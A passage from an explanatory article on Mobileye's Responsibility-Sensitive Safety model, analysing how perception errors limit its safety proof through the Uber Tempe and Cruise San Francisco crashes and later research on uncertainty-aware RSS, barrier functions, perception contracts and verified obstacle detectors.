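The rule fixes a shortcoming of the two-channel design because the Guardian lets the car choose when the other two systems disagree. It can also handle lanes and other quantities that have no yes-or-no form. But it requires a third system that fails independently of the first two. If the Guardian relied on the same camera images as the Primary, a low sun could blind both, and the car would accept a lane that was not there. The theorem assumes independence between three roles instead of three sensors, which is no easier to achieve.

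### Deployment and published evidence

In June 2026 Mobileye announced that it would own and operate a robotaxi service, with other firms supplying the vehicles. It plans to deploy about 100 vehicles in a major American city from 2027 and to reach roughly 17,000 within five years, according to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026). Popa (2026) points out in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that this puts the company in competition with carmakers that buy its self-driving system. The ride-hailing company Lyft had said in 2025 that it would deploy fully autonomous robotaxis with Mobileye's technology in Dallas as soon as 2026.

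These announcements describe planned services. CNA does not mention any car using Mobileye's system that was already carrying passengers without a safety driver, so the announcements are not evidence of how the system performs without one.

The planned fleet would make it practical to test the company's targets directly. If 100 robotaxis each drove ten hours a day, they would cover 365,000 hours a year, taking almost three years to reach the million hours that the 2017 paper associates with one fatal accident by a human driver, and about 137 years to reach 50 million. A fleet of 17,000 would drive 62 million hours a year and reach 50 million in under ten months. By Mobileye's own argument, though, the count would restart with each change to the planner.

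A fleet record would also mix perception errors with every other cause of accidents. To check the argument for redundancy, outsiders would need separate error rates for the camera and radar-lidar channels, and the number of times both failed together on the same drives. Mobileye's outline of its methodology and its page on True Redundancy contain none of these figures. The slides by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz open with a table comparing Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye, and the column for mean time between failures (MTBF) has a question mark for all three.

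## The objection that the proof moves the hard problem into perception

Without separate failure rates for perception and driving policy, outsiders cannot tell how much risk the RSS proof removes. Critics suspect that it removes little, because the hard part of driving safely is knowing what is on the road. An inequality expresses their objection exactly. When a self-driving car crashes, either its perception failed, or another assumption of the proof failed, or everything else was in order and the car made a bad decision. The probability of a crash in an hour of driving is therefore no greater than the sum of three probabilities:

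P(crash) ≤ P(perception fails) + P(another assumption fails) + P(bad decision)

The second term covers worn brakes, bugs in the planner and other road users who break the rules or exceed the agreed limits. The three kinds of failure need not be independent, because any overlap makes the sum a more conservative estimate. RSS reduces the third term to zero but doesn't change the other two, so its benefit depends on how large the third term would be without it.

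Suppose that perception fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and the other assumptions fail once in a million hours. If the planner makes a disastrous decision once in 10,000 hours, the proof cuts the upper bound from 11.1 crashes per 100,000 hours to 1.1. If the planner already makes such a decision only once in ten million hours, the proof cuts the bound from 1.11 to 1.10.

The usual wording of the objection, that RSS moves the hard problem into perception, is slightly unfair, because a car with an unproven planner also has to detect the cyclist. The first term is the same size with or without the proof. But the proof does shift the burden of evidence to the first two terms. Once it covers the planner, any claim about the safety of the whole car depends on those terms, and the theorem provides no figure for either.

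### Early criticism

In May 2018 Mobileye announced it would test up to 100 cars in Jerusalem. During a demonstration for Israeli television journalists, one of its cars drove through a red light. The incident opens Ars Technica's *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there’s a problem* (2018), a critique of the company's plan for validating safety. If the car misread the light, RSS could not have prevented the error.

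Ars Technica argued that even if the mathematics was flawless, the model might rest on assumptions that do not hold on real roads, and engineers might make mistakes when turning it into code. The article accepted that RSS could be a useful way to reason about safety, but criticized Mobileye's claim that the company could verify a thousandfold improvement on human drivers without billions of miles of road testing. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, added that combining two perception systems takes a lot of code, which can have its own bugs. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but said that somebody would have to show that they were true in practice.

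The article also suggested a commercial reason for Mobileye's interest in proofs. Waymo was building a taxi service, so it could begin in a few sunny suburbs and expand as its cars improved. Mobileye supplied carmakers, whose customers expect to drive anywhere, so it could not start in easy conditions and gradually test harder ones. This possible motive does not affect whether the proof is sound. With its planned robotaxi service, Mobileye could now expand gradually too.

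### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

In 2024 David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy, defended RSS as an example of how formal proofs could help make AI systems safe in the physical world. He proposed building a car's safety case in layers. The operating system would have a core proved free of certain faults, RSS would govern driving decisions, and conventional reliability analysis would supply failure rates for the sensors. A neural network could still do the driving, as long as simple, verified code blocked any command that broke the rules.

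Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that reliability analysis works well for known hazards and for components such as brakes, but is difficult to extend to perception. A perception system has to estimate its own uncertainty so that the car can drive cautiously when the system may be wrong. Dietterich considered this problem solved for scenes like those in the system's training data. In unfamiliar scenes, the system has to detect that something is new, which it can do only if its internal representation separates new things from familiar ones. If a network represents a rider on a new kind of electric vehicle exactly as it represents a person standing still, no later calculation can tell them apart. Dietterich thought that nobody could guarantee that this would not happen, and concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require perfect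 knowledge of one's own ignorance.

He extended the argument to predicting how animals, toddlers and people on new kinds of vehicle will move. RSS partly addresses this by replacing predictions with worst-case limits. But somebody has to choose a limit for each kind of road user, and the car has to recognise which kind it is facing.

Manheim accepted Dietterich's general claim but denied that it affected the narrower task of designing cars that do not cause accidents. He compared RSS to a proof that a program has no exploitable bugs, which is worth having even though an attacker could still trick an employee into revealing a password. The analogy suits the second term of the inequality better than the first. A tricked employee is outside the program, much as a reckless driver is outside the car, but perception is part of the car. If perception misses a cyclist and the car hits her, the car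 has caused the accident by RSS's definition.

Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety proved under certain assumptions. Researchers could measure progress by how much they shrank the assumptions. Manheim liked the phrase and added it to the title of his essay. By then they largely agreed about what such a proof achieves, but still disagreed about whether engineers can treat perception like any other component with a failure rate.

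Another reader objected to Manheim's original statement that cars following RSS would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong, pointing out that the road might be slippery or the software might misread the road's layout. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, illegal acts by others and lightning strikes. All these exceptions belong in the second term, which is easy to forget when the argument is about perception.

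Dietterich's argument rules out a proof that the first term is zero, but engineers can still measure the term by counting a fleet's failures. A fleet that drives long enough will meet unfamiliar things, including ones no engineer thought of, at roughly the rate they occur. The count becomes less reliable as roads change, for example when a new kind of scooter goes on sale. Dietterich drew a similar lesson from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as something an organisation must continually maintain through monitoring, investigation of near misses and redesign.

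### Tempe, 2018

After the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, Shashua and his colleagues played the police video on a television monitor, filmed the screen and ran Mobileye's driver-assistance software on that footage. Even with such poor images, the software detected Herzberg about a second before impact.

The car's data later showed that Uber's system had detected her much earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away and the car was travelling at almost 20 m/s (44 mph). She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

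| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
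| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which showed that it was moving across the road. The software also didn't account for pedestrians crossing between junctions, although Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators routinely encountered people doing so. The system reported no sensor faults during the trip.

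A planner following RSS would have received the same faulty description. For about four seconds, the sensing state contained an object standing in the next lane or moving along it, which gives a car no reason to brake. RSS would have classified the situation as dangerous 1.5 seconds before impact, when the object was partly in the car's lane and about 28 m away. With the parameters of the worked example, the safe distance from a stationary object at that speed is about 63 m. If the car had then braked at 4 m/s² after half a second, the minimum that RSS requires, it would still have hit her at about 34 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph.

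With correct perception, the same rules would have saved Herzberg. The RSS paper requires a car to brake for a pedestrian who enters the road at a safe distance, even if the pedestrian doesn't have priority, and Herzberg was already on the road when the car was 107 m away. Tempe is a strong example for the critics because a planner with a safety proof would have made little difference until perception improved.

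But the car also made a bad decision. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly placed an obstacle in the car's path. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed. In such emergencies the software suppressed braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over, and did not alert the operator when the suppression began. If a crash was still unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. If the brakes had delivered 7 m/s² immediately, the car would have been travelling at about 18 mph when it reached her. RSS forbids a planner from waiting like this once its response time has passed.

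The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to disable the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, allow for people crossing between junctions, and brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking with more than four seconds left. The improvement therefore came from perception and path prediction, because a car that brakes that early avoids the emergency.

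### San Francisco, 2023

The crash of a driverless Cruise taxi on 2 October 2023 involves all three terms. A woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then moved off again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 m). According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the police considered the Nissan's driver, who had fled, "most at fault".

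*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from this report and a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired. About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and the Cruise car stopped tracking her reliably about a second after the Nissan hit her. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when it was 21.5 feet (6.6 m) away and travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s). Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The car sent its braking command about half a second later.

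Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported Exponent's finding that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent also concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman reads the same evidence less favourably, arguing that a pedestrian stranded in traffic one lane away was a warning many drivers would have heeded, and that the tracking failed before she entered the car's lane. His reading fits the timeline better, because a car can slow down in response to such a warning even though nobody could have predicted exactly where she would land.

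The dragging resulted from a clearer perception error. The software mistook the collision for a side impact, partly because the car's own body hid the woman from its lidar. One-twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person. The car stopped again only because her body made a wheel slip. RSS forbids a stationary car from setting off when someone is too close in front, but the rule has no effect if that person is missing from the sensing state.

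Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for its remote operators, since it had just hit something and had recently lost track of a pedestrian. Waiting would have been a better decision even with faulty perception. RSS has no such rule, because it assumes the sensing state is true and does not specify when a car should treat it as unreliable.

He identifies another questionable decision several seconds earlier. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up towards her by about 8 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. RSS requires only that the car can still stop in time. It therefore eliminates decisions that are bad by its own definition but still allows some that a traffic court would call bad.

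### Fault and harm

The Cruise crash also illustrates a related complaint, that a car guaranteed not to be at fault can still do harm. With the parameters of the worked example, the safe distance from a stationary person at 8.2 m/s is 15 m. The woman entered the lane 6.6 m ahead of the car, so RSS would not have held the car responsible for the first impact if it had otherwise responded properly. This result depends on the parameters, which regulators have not yet set. With a response time of 0.1 s and braking of 7 m/s², the safe distance falls to 5.9 m, so she would have entered at a safe distance and the car would have been responsible for hitting her.

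RSS also assigns responsibility without directly determining what caused the crash. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues criticise this in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), because causation is an important condition for responsibility in law. They instead measure how much one road user's action reduces the collision-free actions available to another, compared with what the first was expected to do. This gives a degree of causal responsibility instead of a yes or no. The measure needs a standard of expected behaviour, which they suggest RSS could supply for road traffic.

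Soon after RSS appeared, some critics suspected that Mobileye had designed it to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, called this a misunderstanding and said that human judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as blame. To escape a collision, a car may cross a solid line or break other traffic laws, provided it does not cause a separate crash. RSS does not let the car choose a crash that seems less severe, because the car might miss something, such as a baby in the other vehicle. Shashua added that society could allow such choices by assigning blame for the whole chain of events to whoever started it.

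Mobileye also replies that no car in traffic can be guaranteed to avoid all harm. Manheim similarly wrote that a system able to prevent every bad outcome would need the power to control everyone else.

These replies are a fair defence of the rules, but the proof still covers only fault, not harm. The duty to take evasive action depends on finding a safe manoeuvre, and the theorem does not establish how often the car will find one. Two cars could both comply with RSS while one was much better at avoiding crashes caused by other people's mistakes, and only testing would reveal the difference.

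Shashua challenged critics to find an accident in which blame under RSS differs from common sense. Mobileye had found none in 37 scenarios covering 99.4 per cent of the six million crashes in a federal study. This is useful evidence that the rules are reasonable, but Mobileye assigned blame after the facts were known, whereas a car has to establish them while driving. Shashua assumes in his article that this is easy, writing that "Machines have highly accurate information about the environment around them", but the cars in Tempe and San Francisco lacked such information.

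### How large is the decision term?

The two crashes show that the third term was not negligible in Uber's and Cruise's systems. Uber's engineers had deliberately programmed a delay before emergency braking, and Cruise's car moved off within a twentieth of a second of stopping after a collision. A formal rule for driving decisions would have exposed Uber's delay before anyone was hurt. However, two crashes cannot establish what share of failures comes from perception, and neither can the 2025 modelling study, which assumed good perception.

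Counting failures by type is difficult because developers define the boundary between perception and decisions differently. Uber's software reclassified Herzberg and discarded her earlier positions, which one analyst might record as a perception error, another as a prediction error and a third as a design fault in the software. A usable count would need a single definition shared by all companies, the number of hours driven, and near misses as well as crashes, since serious crashes are rare.

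RSS could supply part of that definition. Given a log of the sensing state, an investigator can calculate the proper response at each moment and check whether the car carried it out. If it didn't, the fault lies in the planner's software or in the machinery that carries out its commands. If the car complied and still crashed, the investigator can compare the log with the raw sensor recordings to find out whether perception was wrong or another assumption failed.

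## The case for putting perception error inside the guarantee

Several groups have worked on weakening the largest assumption in RSS, that perception is correct, which is the kind of progress Dietterich had in mind. They prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as perception errors stay within a stated bound. No perception system is always correct, but a good one might never overestimate a speed by more than 2 m/s, so the weaker assumption could be true.

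In the worked example, both cars drive at 20 m/s and the rear car needs a gap of 40.4 m. Suppose the rear car's perception can overestimate the front car's speed by up to 2 m/s. A reading of 20 m/s could then come from a car doing 18 m/s, which stops in 20.25 m instead of 25 m, so the required gap rises to 45.1 m. If perception can also overestimate the gap by up to 5 per cent, a true gap of 45.1 m could appear as 47.4 m, so the planner must treat any measured gap below 47.4 m as dangerous.

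With this higher threshold the proof by induction works as before, because every gap that the planner accepts is safe even when both errors are at their worst. The weaker assumption requires the car to keep the extra 7 m even when its readings are exact.

### Carrying uncertainty into RSS

*PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020), short for perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS, applied this idea to RSS. The work came from the University of Waterloo and Intel, which then owned Mobileye. In PURSS, perception gives the planner a set of possible scenes instead of a single one. Engineers choose a confidence level, and the set must be large enough to contain the true scene with that probability. A speed becomes an interval, and an object that might be a pedestrian or a cyclist gets both labels or a broader one that covers them. The car may take an action only if RSS permits it in every scene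 in the set.

Salay and colleagues consider a front car that perception measures at 30 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The speed becomes an interval of 29 to 31 m/s at 68 per cent confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95 per cent. With the rear car also at 30 m/s and the other parameters of the worked example, the safe distance is 79.1 m for an exact reading, 82.8 m at 68 per cent confidence and 86.4 m at 95 per cent.

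Even at 95 per cent confidence, the true speed would be below the interval in about one reading in forty, which is far too often for a system that has to prevent crashes. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the interval would have to extend about six standard deviations below the reading for the true speed to fall below it only once in a billion readings. The safe distance would then be 99.4 m. Real perception errors may not follow a normal distribution that far out, so the distance needed for such confidence is hard to calculate.

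The method relies on learned components to estimate their own uncertainty, and Salay and colleagues point out that this works only if the components are calibrated. When a calibrated component gives 95 per cent confidence, it is right 95 per cent of the time. An overconfident component produces intervals that are too narrow, and the planner cannot detect this.

PURSS also gives a precise test of which perception errors matter. In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, slides presented while the PURSS paper was under review, Czarnecki calls an error irrelevant to safety if the perceived scene and the true one permit the same actions. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) turns this into a testing criterion, under which perception creates a potential risk if the perceived scene permits an action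 that the true scene forbids. Mobileye's concept of a safety-critical miss is similar but cruder, because it depends only on whether the car recognises that a situation is dangerous.

Czarnecki uses the same reasoning to set different requirements for different perception tasks. Perception has to determine whether anything is obstructing the car's lane, and locate it to within 5 cm, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error. He allows a one-in-10,000 chance of error in determining whether the obstruction is a moving vehicle or a stationary object, with a distance error of 25 cm and a speed error of 0.5 m/s. When the car needs more certainty than that, it treats the obstruction as stationary. In the worked example, this would mean keeping a gap of 65.4 m instead of 40.4 m.

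These numbers are requirements, and Czarnecki did not think anyone could meet the strictest. In his slides, he concludes that engineers cannot yet assure machine learning to the level collision avoidance needs, and recommends using it to anticipate risks further ahead.

PURSS might have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software gave the planner only one classification and one path for Elaine Herzberg at a time. If the software had passed on all the possibilities, including that something was crossing the road, the car would have had to slow down. But the software didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a junction, so its set of possible scenes might not have included the real one.

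Later work has varied the method. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) limits the probability that the car keeps less space clear than it would have with perfect perception, instead of setting a limit for each measurement. *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Wu and colleagues) adjusts the RSS parameters to the perceptual risk in each scenario, because fixed parameters may be unsafe in some scenarios and inefficient in others. Both papers attempt the trade-off that Salay and colleagues left for future work when they accepted that greater caution may hold up the car's progress.

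### Barrier functions that allow for error

The same idea works for robots other than cars. Engineers often build a robot's safety filter from a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the robot's state. h is zero or more when the state is in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter lets h fall more slowly as the robot gets closer to the edge of the safe set.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall, and let h be its distance from the wall in metres. One possible rule is that the robot may approach at no more than h metres per second. At 3 m from the wall it may approach at up to 3 m/s, at 0.5 m it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and at the wall it has to stop. A robot that follows this rule can therefore never hit the wall.

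In general, the rate at which h changes is F(x) + G(x)·u. F is the part that results from the robot's own motion, and G(x)·u is the part that results from the command u. The barrier condition is:

F(x) + G(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 that sets how fast h may fall. If every command satisfies the condition, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. The filter replaces the command from the robot's ordinary controller with the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

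All of this requires the true state x, but a robot that relies on a camera has only an estimate, x̂. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the estimate is never further than ε from the truth and use a stricter condition:

F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the fastest rates at which F, α(h) and G can change as the state changes. The true state is at most ε from the estimate, so the terms of the original condition differ between the two states by no more than the amount subtracted. A command that passes the stricter test at the estimated state must therefore also pass the original test at the true state. A larger command |u| requires a larger margin because the robot has only an estimate of the command's effect.

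In the wall example, F is zero and G is constant, so only L₂ matters, and it equals 1. If the distance reading can be wrong by up to 0.2 m, a robot that reads 3 m may approach at 2.8 m/s at most. As ε shrinks to zero, the stricter condition becomes the original one.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance itself. The safe set limited how far and how fast it could tilt. They subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured tilt angle. The ordinary filter let the vehicle leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter, set to ε = 0.2, kept it inside.

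They then replaced the artificial error with a learned model that estimated position and tilt from camera images. They trained it on 800 images spread evenly over the range of positions and angles. Again, only the robust filter kept the vehicle safe. The largest estimation error in that run was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, so the theorem did not cover the run even though the vehicle stayed safe.

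In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a real Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. They also combined the method with a technique for building safe sets in which the vehicle always has a way to stay safe.

The 2020 theorem assumes that each measurement could have come from only one state. That is reasonable for a fixed camera watching a single Segway, but false on a street where a parked van can hide a child, because the image is the same whether or not a child is there. Dean and colleagues left sensors that cannot fully determine the state to future work.

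### When no safe command is left

If the error bound is too large, there may be no command that is safe for every state that fits the reading. Suppose the robot near the wall reads a distance of 0.1 m with an error of up to 0.2 m. The stricter condition requires it to back away at 0.1 m/s or more, so a robot that cannot reverse has no permitted command.

Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*, generalised PURSS into an automated procedure for determining when this happens. The procedure starts with a controller proved safe under perfect perception, then tracks both the true state and the perceived state. The controller chooses its action from the perceived state, but the action affects the true state, so the procedure checks whether the true state is safe.

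Their example is a system that must keep a swimming pool between 30 and 40°C, using a thermometer that may be wrong by 3°C. If the thermometer shows 29°C, the original controller may heat the water by 11 degrees. But the true temperature could be 32°C, in which case the pool would reach 43°C. The true temperature must be between 26 and 32°C, so heating by 4 to 8 degrees is always safe.

To find such a repair, the software first looks for an action that the original controller could have taken in every state that fits the reading. If it finds none, it lets the controller use an action in a situation that engineers did not design it for, as long as the result is safe in every case. For the pool, neither repair works if the thermometer error exceeds 5°C, because the possible temperatures then span more than the ten degrees of the permitted range. Kobayashi and colleagues say that the developer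 then has to buy better sensors or relax the safety requirement.

Dean and colleagues describe a common workaround: letting the filter break the barrier condition at a heavy penalty. The filter then always finds a command, and if the violation is small, it is possible to prove a limit on how far the robot strays from the safe set. But the original guarantee no longer holds. Unlike a pool heater, a car can usually brake, so a large error bound is more likely to make it slow or stationary than to leave it without a permitted action, although stopping in a motorway lane has its own dangers.

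### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign calls a bound on perception error a perception contract. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares it to a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph, so a driver who keeps the reading at least 5 mph below the limit will never speed.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define the contract as a rule that gives, for each true state, a set of possible readings. It has to meet two conditions:

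- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the actual reading belongs to the set.
- Correctness: if the controller acts on any reading in the set, the vehicle stays in its safe set.

Engineers can prove correctness because it depends on the controller and the equations of motion, but they check conformance against data because it depends on how a neural network responds to fog, rain and glare. In earlier work on a lane-keeping system, Mitra's group established correctness by analysing the program and conformance by testing. The group has also used contracts to verify an automated drone landing and drones flying in formation. In 2024 Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees by landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aeroplane.

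A contract starts from the true state, which a moving vehicle doesn't know. Miao and colleagues therefore run it backwards while the vehicle is driving:

1. Find all the true states that could have produced the current reading.
2. Choose the riskiest of those that lie in the safe set.
3. Give the controller the reading that a perfect sensor would have produced in that state.

With the error bounds from the start of this section, the controller would treat a reading of 47.4 m and 20 m/s as 45.1 m and 18 m/s.

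They prove that the corrected vehicle stays in its safe set if perception conforms to the contract. The true state is then one of the candidates, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The proof also assumes that any command that keeps a riskier state safe will keep a less risky one safe too. This assumption suits braking, since braking hard enough for a car 45 m away is also enough for one 47 m away. It suits steering less well, because a right turn that keeps a car at the left edge of its lane from leaving it could push a car near the right edge out of the lane. If both positions fit the reading, choosing the riskier one does not determine which way to steer.

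Miao and colleagues tested the correction in CARLA, a driving simulator. One car followed another along a lane, using one neural network to detect the vehicle ahead and a second to find the lane. The RSS formula determined when the following car braked in an emergency. They combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers to make 54 scenarios.

The car completed all 54 journeys safely with perfect readings. With its own perception, it completed only the nine in clear weather and crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73 per cent, and lengthened the journeys by 2.8 per cent on average. Miao and colleagues found that in all 12 remaining failures the true state had at some point been outside the set of candidates, so perception had failed to meet the contract.

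The results also depended heavily on the controller. Each of the three had 15 unsafe scenarios, and the correction made all 15 safe with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third.

### Bounds learned from data

Miao and colleagues estimated their contract from data rather than deriving it from the workings of the neural networks. They drove a simulated car for three hours, recorded 5,000 pairs of readings and true states, and trained another network to estimate which states could have produced a given reading. On new data from the simulator, its estimates included the true state 91.2 per cent of the time, but the theorem requires 100 per cent. That failure rate, about one in eleven, is far higher than the one in a billion that Czarnecki wanted for obstructions in the lane.

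Miao and colleagues acknowledge the gap and reply that any method that learns a contract from data has the same problem. They plan to use contracts to search for the environments in which perception fails. That would help engineers find weaknesses, but the bound would still be estimated rather than proven.

Some methods at least show where data is lacking. In a simplified model, Dean and colleagues bound the estimation error at a given state by Cr + s/√n, where n is the number of training examples within a distance r of that state, and C and s are constants. Quadrupling the number of nearby examples halves the second term. With no examples nearby, the bound is infinite, so the filter cannot guarantee safety there. They use the formula to calculate how densely engineers must collect data in each part of the safe set. This requirement covers only the state variables, such as a Segway's position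 and angle, so a dataset could meet it even if every image came from the same sunny afternoon.

Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, gives a firmer basis for such bounds. Engineers measure a system's errors on examples held back from training, then set a limit that a new error will exceed with no more than a chosen probability. A single limit has to be wide enough for the hardest situations, so it is wider than necessary in easier ones. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore lets the limit vary with the state and combines it with formal verification of the vehicle's behaviour.

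The probability is valid only if new cases resemble the old ones. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) set out to identify the factors that make learned perception uncertain so that engineers could measure them. Czarnecki's slides list seven, including how hard the scene is to interpret and how much the roads differ from those in the training data. According to Czarnecki, software that detects unfamiliar inputs was still far from useful in practice.

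Dietterich's objection therefore applies to the bound too. Nobody can prove that a network's error will stay below 2 m/s for a kind of vehicle it has never encountered. Mitra told Quanta Magazine that his group offers a statistical guarantee of whether a network meets its bounds. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, who works with the group, told the magazine that most errors happen "when we do things that we think we know".

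Engineers can at least test the bound. If the error limit is 2 m/s, they can count how often recorded errors exceed it. If that happens too often, they can widen the limit and calculate how much further back the car must stay.

### Missed objects

A bound on measurement error applies only to objects that perception has detected. If perception overestimates the front car's speed, the planner can subtract 2 m/s to be safe. If perception misses the car altogether, the planner has no speed to correct and no gap to compare with 47.4 m. Without a speed estimate, the planner could still treat a detected front car as stationary and keep 65.4 m away, but it cannot keep its distance from a car that is missing from the sensing state.

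Measurement-robust barrier functions have the same limit. They represent the state as a fixed-length list of numbers and the error as the difference between two such lists. A scene with one car and a scene with none have lists of different lengths, so no value of ε covers the difference. Werling and colleagues likewise model discrete failures, such as a missed pedestrian, separately from continuous ones.

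PURSS and perception contracts can include missed objects in principle, because both work with sets. A contract could state that when a vehicle is ahead, perception may report an empty road. But then any reading of an empty road might hide a vehicle just in front of the bumper, and the car could never move. To be useful, the contract has to state where perception cannot miss anything, for example within 70 m in daylight. That is a much stronger claim than a margin of error, and the methods for widening margins do not establish it. Fog and rain make it even harder to establish. In one of the bad-weather scenes that Miao and colleagues show, the detector missed a vehicle.

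### A simpler detector for obstacles

One way to support a guarantee that covers perception error is to add a detector simple enough to verify. The idea comes from the simplex architecture in control engineering, which pairs a complex controller with a simple, reliable one that takes over near the limits of safety. Hasuo shows how RSS fits this design. The complex planner drives until an RSS condition is about to fail, then a simple controller carries out the proper response until the situation is safe and the planner can resume. This protects the car from planner errors but not from perception errors.

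*Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same design to perception. A mission layer, which may contain any amount of machine learning, drives the car. A separate safety layer contains only software that engineers can analyse and verify. Its detector uses a conventional algorithm to group lidar measurements into objects. It does not classify the objects, since a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. If the mission layer misses an obstacle that the car might hit, the safety layer overrides the mission layer.

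The guarantee comes from geometry. As Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, summarise the group's earlier work, the detector is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The car can detect taller obstacles from further away, and it must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

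Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.3 m. The detector is then certain to find an obstacle 1 m high from 70 m away. The car in the worked example needs 65.4 m to stop for a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, so it is safe at that speed. An obstacle 0.5 m high is certain to be detected only within 20 m, which limits the car to about 10 m/s. The guarantee does not apply at any distance to obstacles lower than 0.3 m, so with these values it would not cover the baby lying on the road in Shashua's example of an unreasonable risk.

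Bansal and colleagues tested the 2022 design in a simulator, with Baidu's Apollo driving software as the mission layer. They reproduced the kind of missed obstacle they had found in reports of real crashes, and the safety layer protected the car within the limits of the guarantee.

The design's detector reports only whether something is there, so it would probably have made less difference in Tempe, where the software detected Herzberg early but misclassified her and wrongly predicted her path.

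The safety layer can also be too cautious. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues admit that the previous version could slow the car considerably even when the learned software was working correctly, because its only response was a full stop. In the new version, the safety layer first reports which limit the mission layer's plan has broken and requests another plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. If not, the safety layer takes over as before. The safety layer therefore either checks or chooses every final command.

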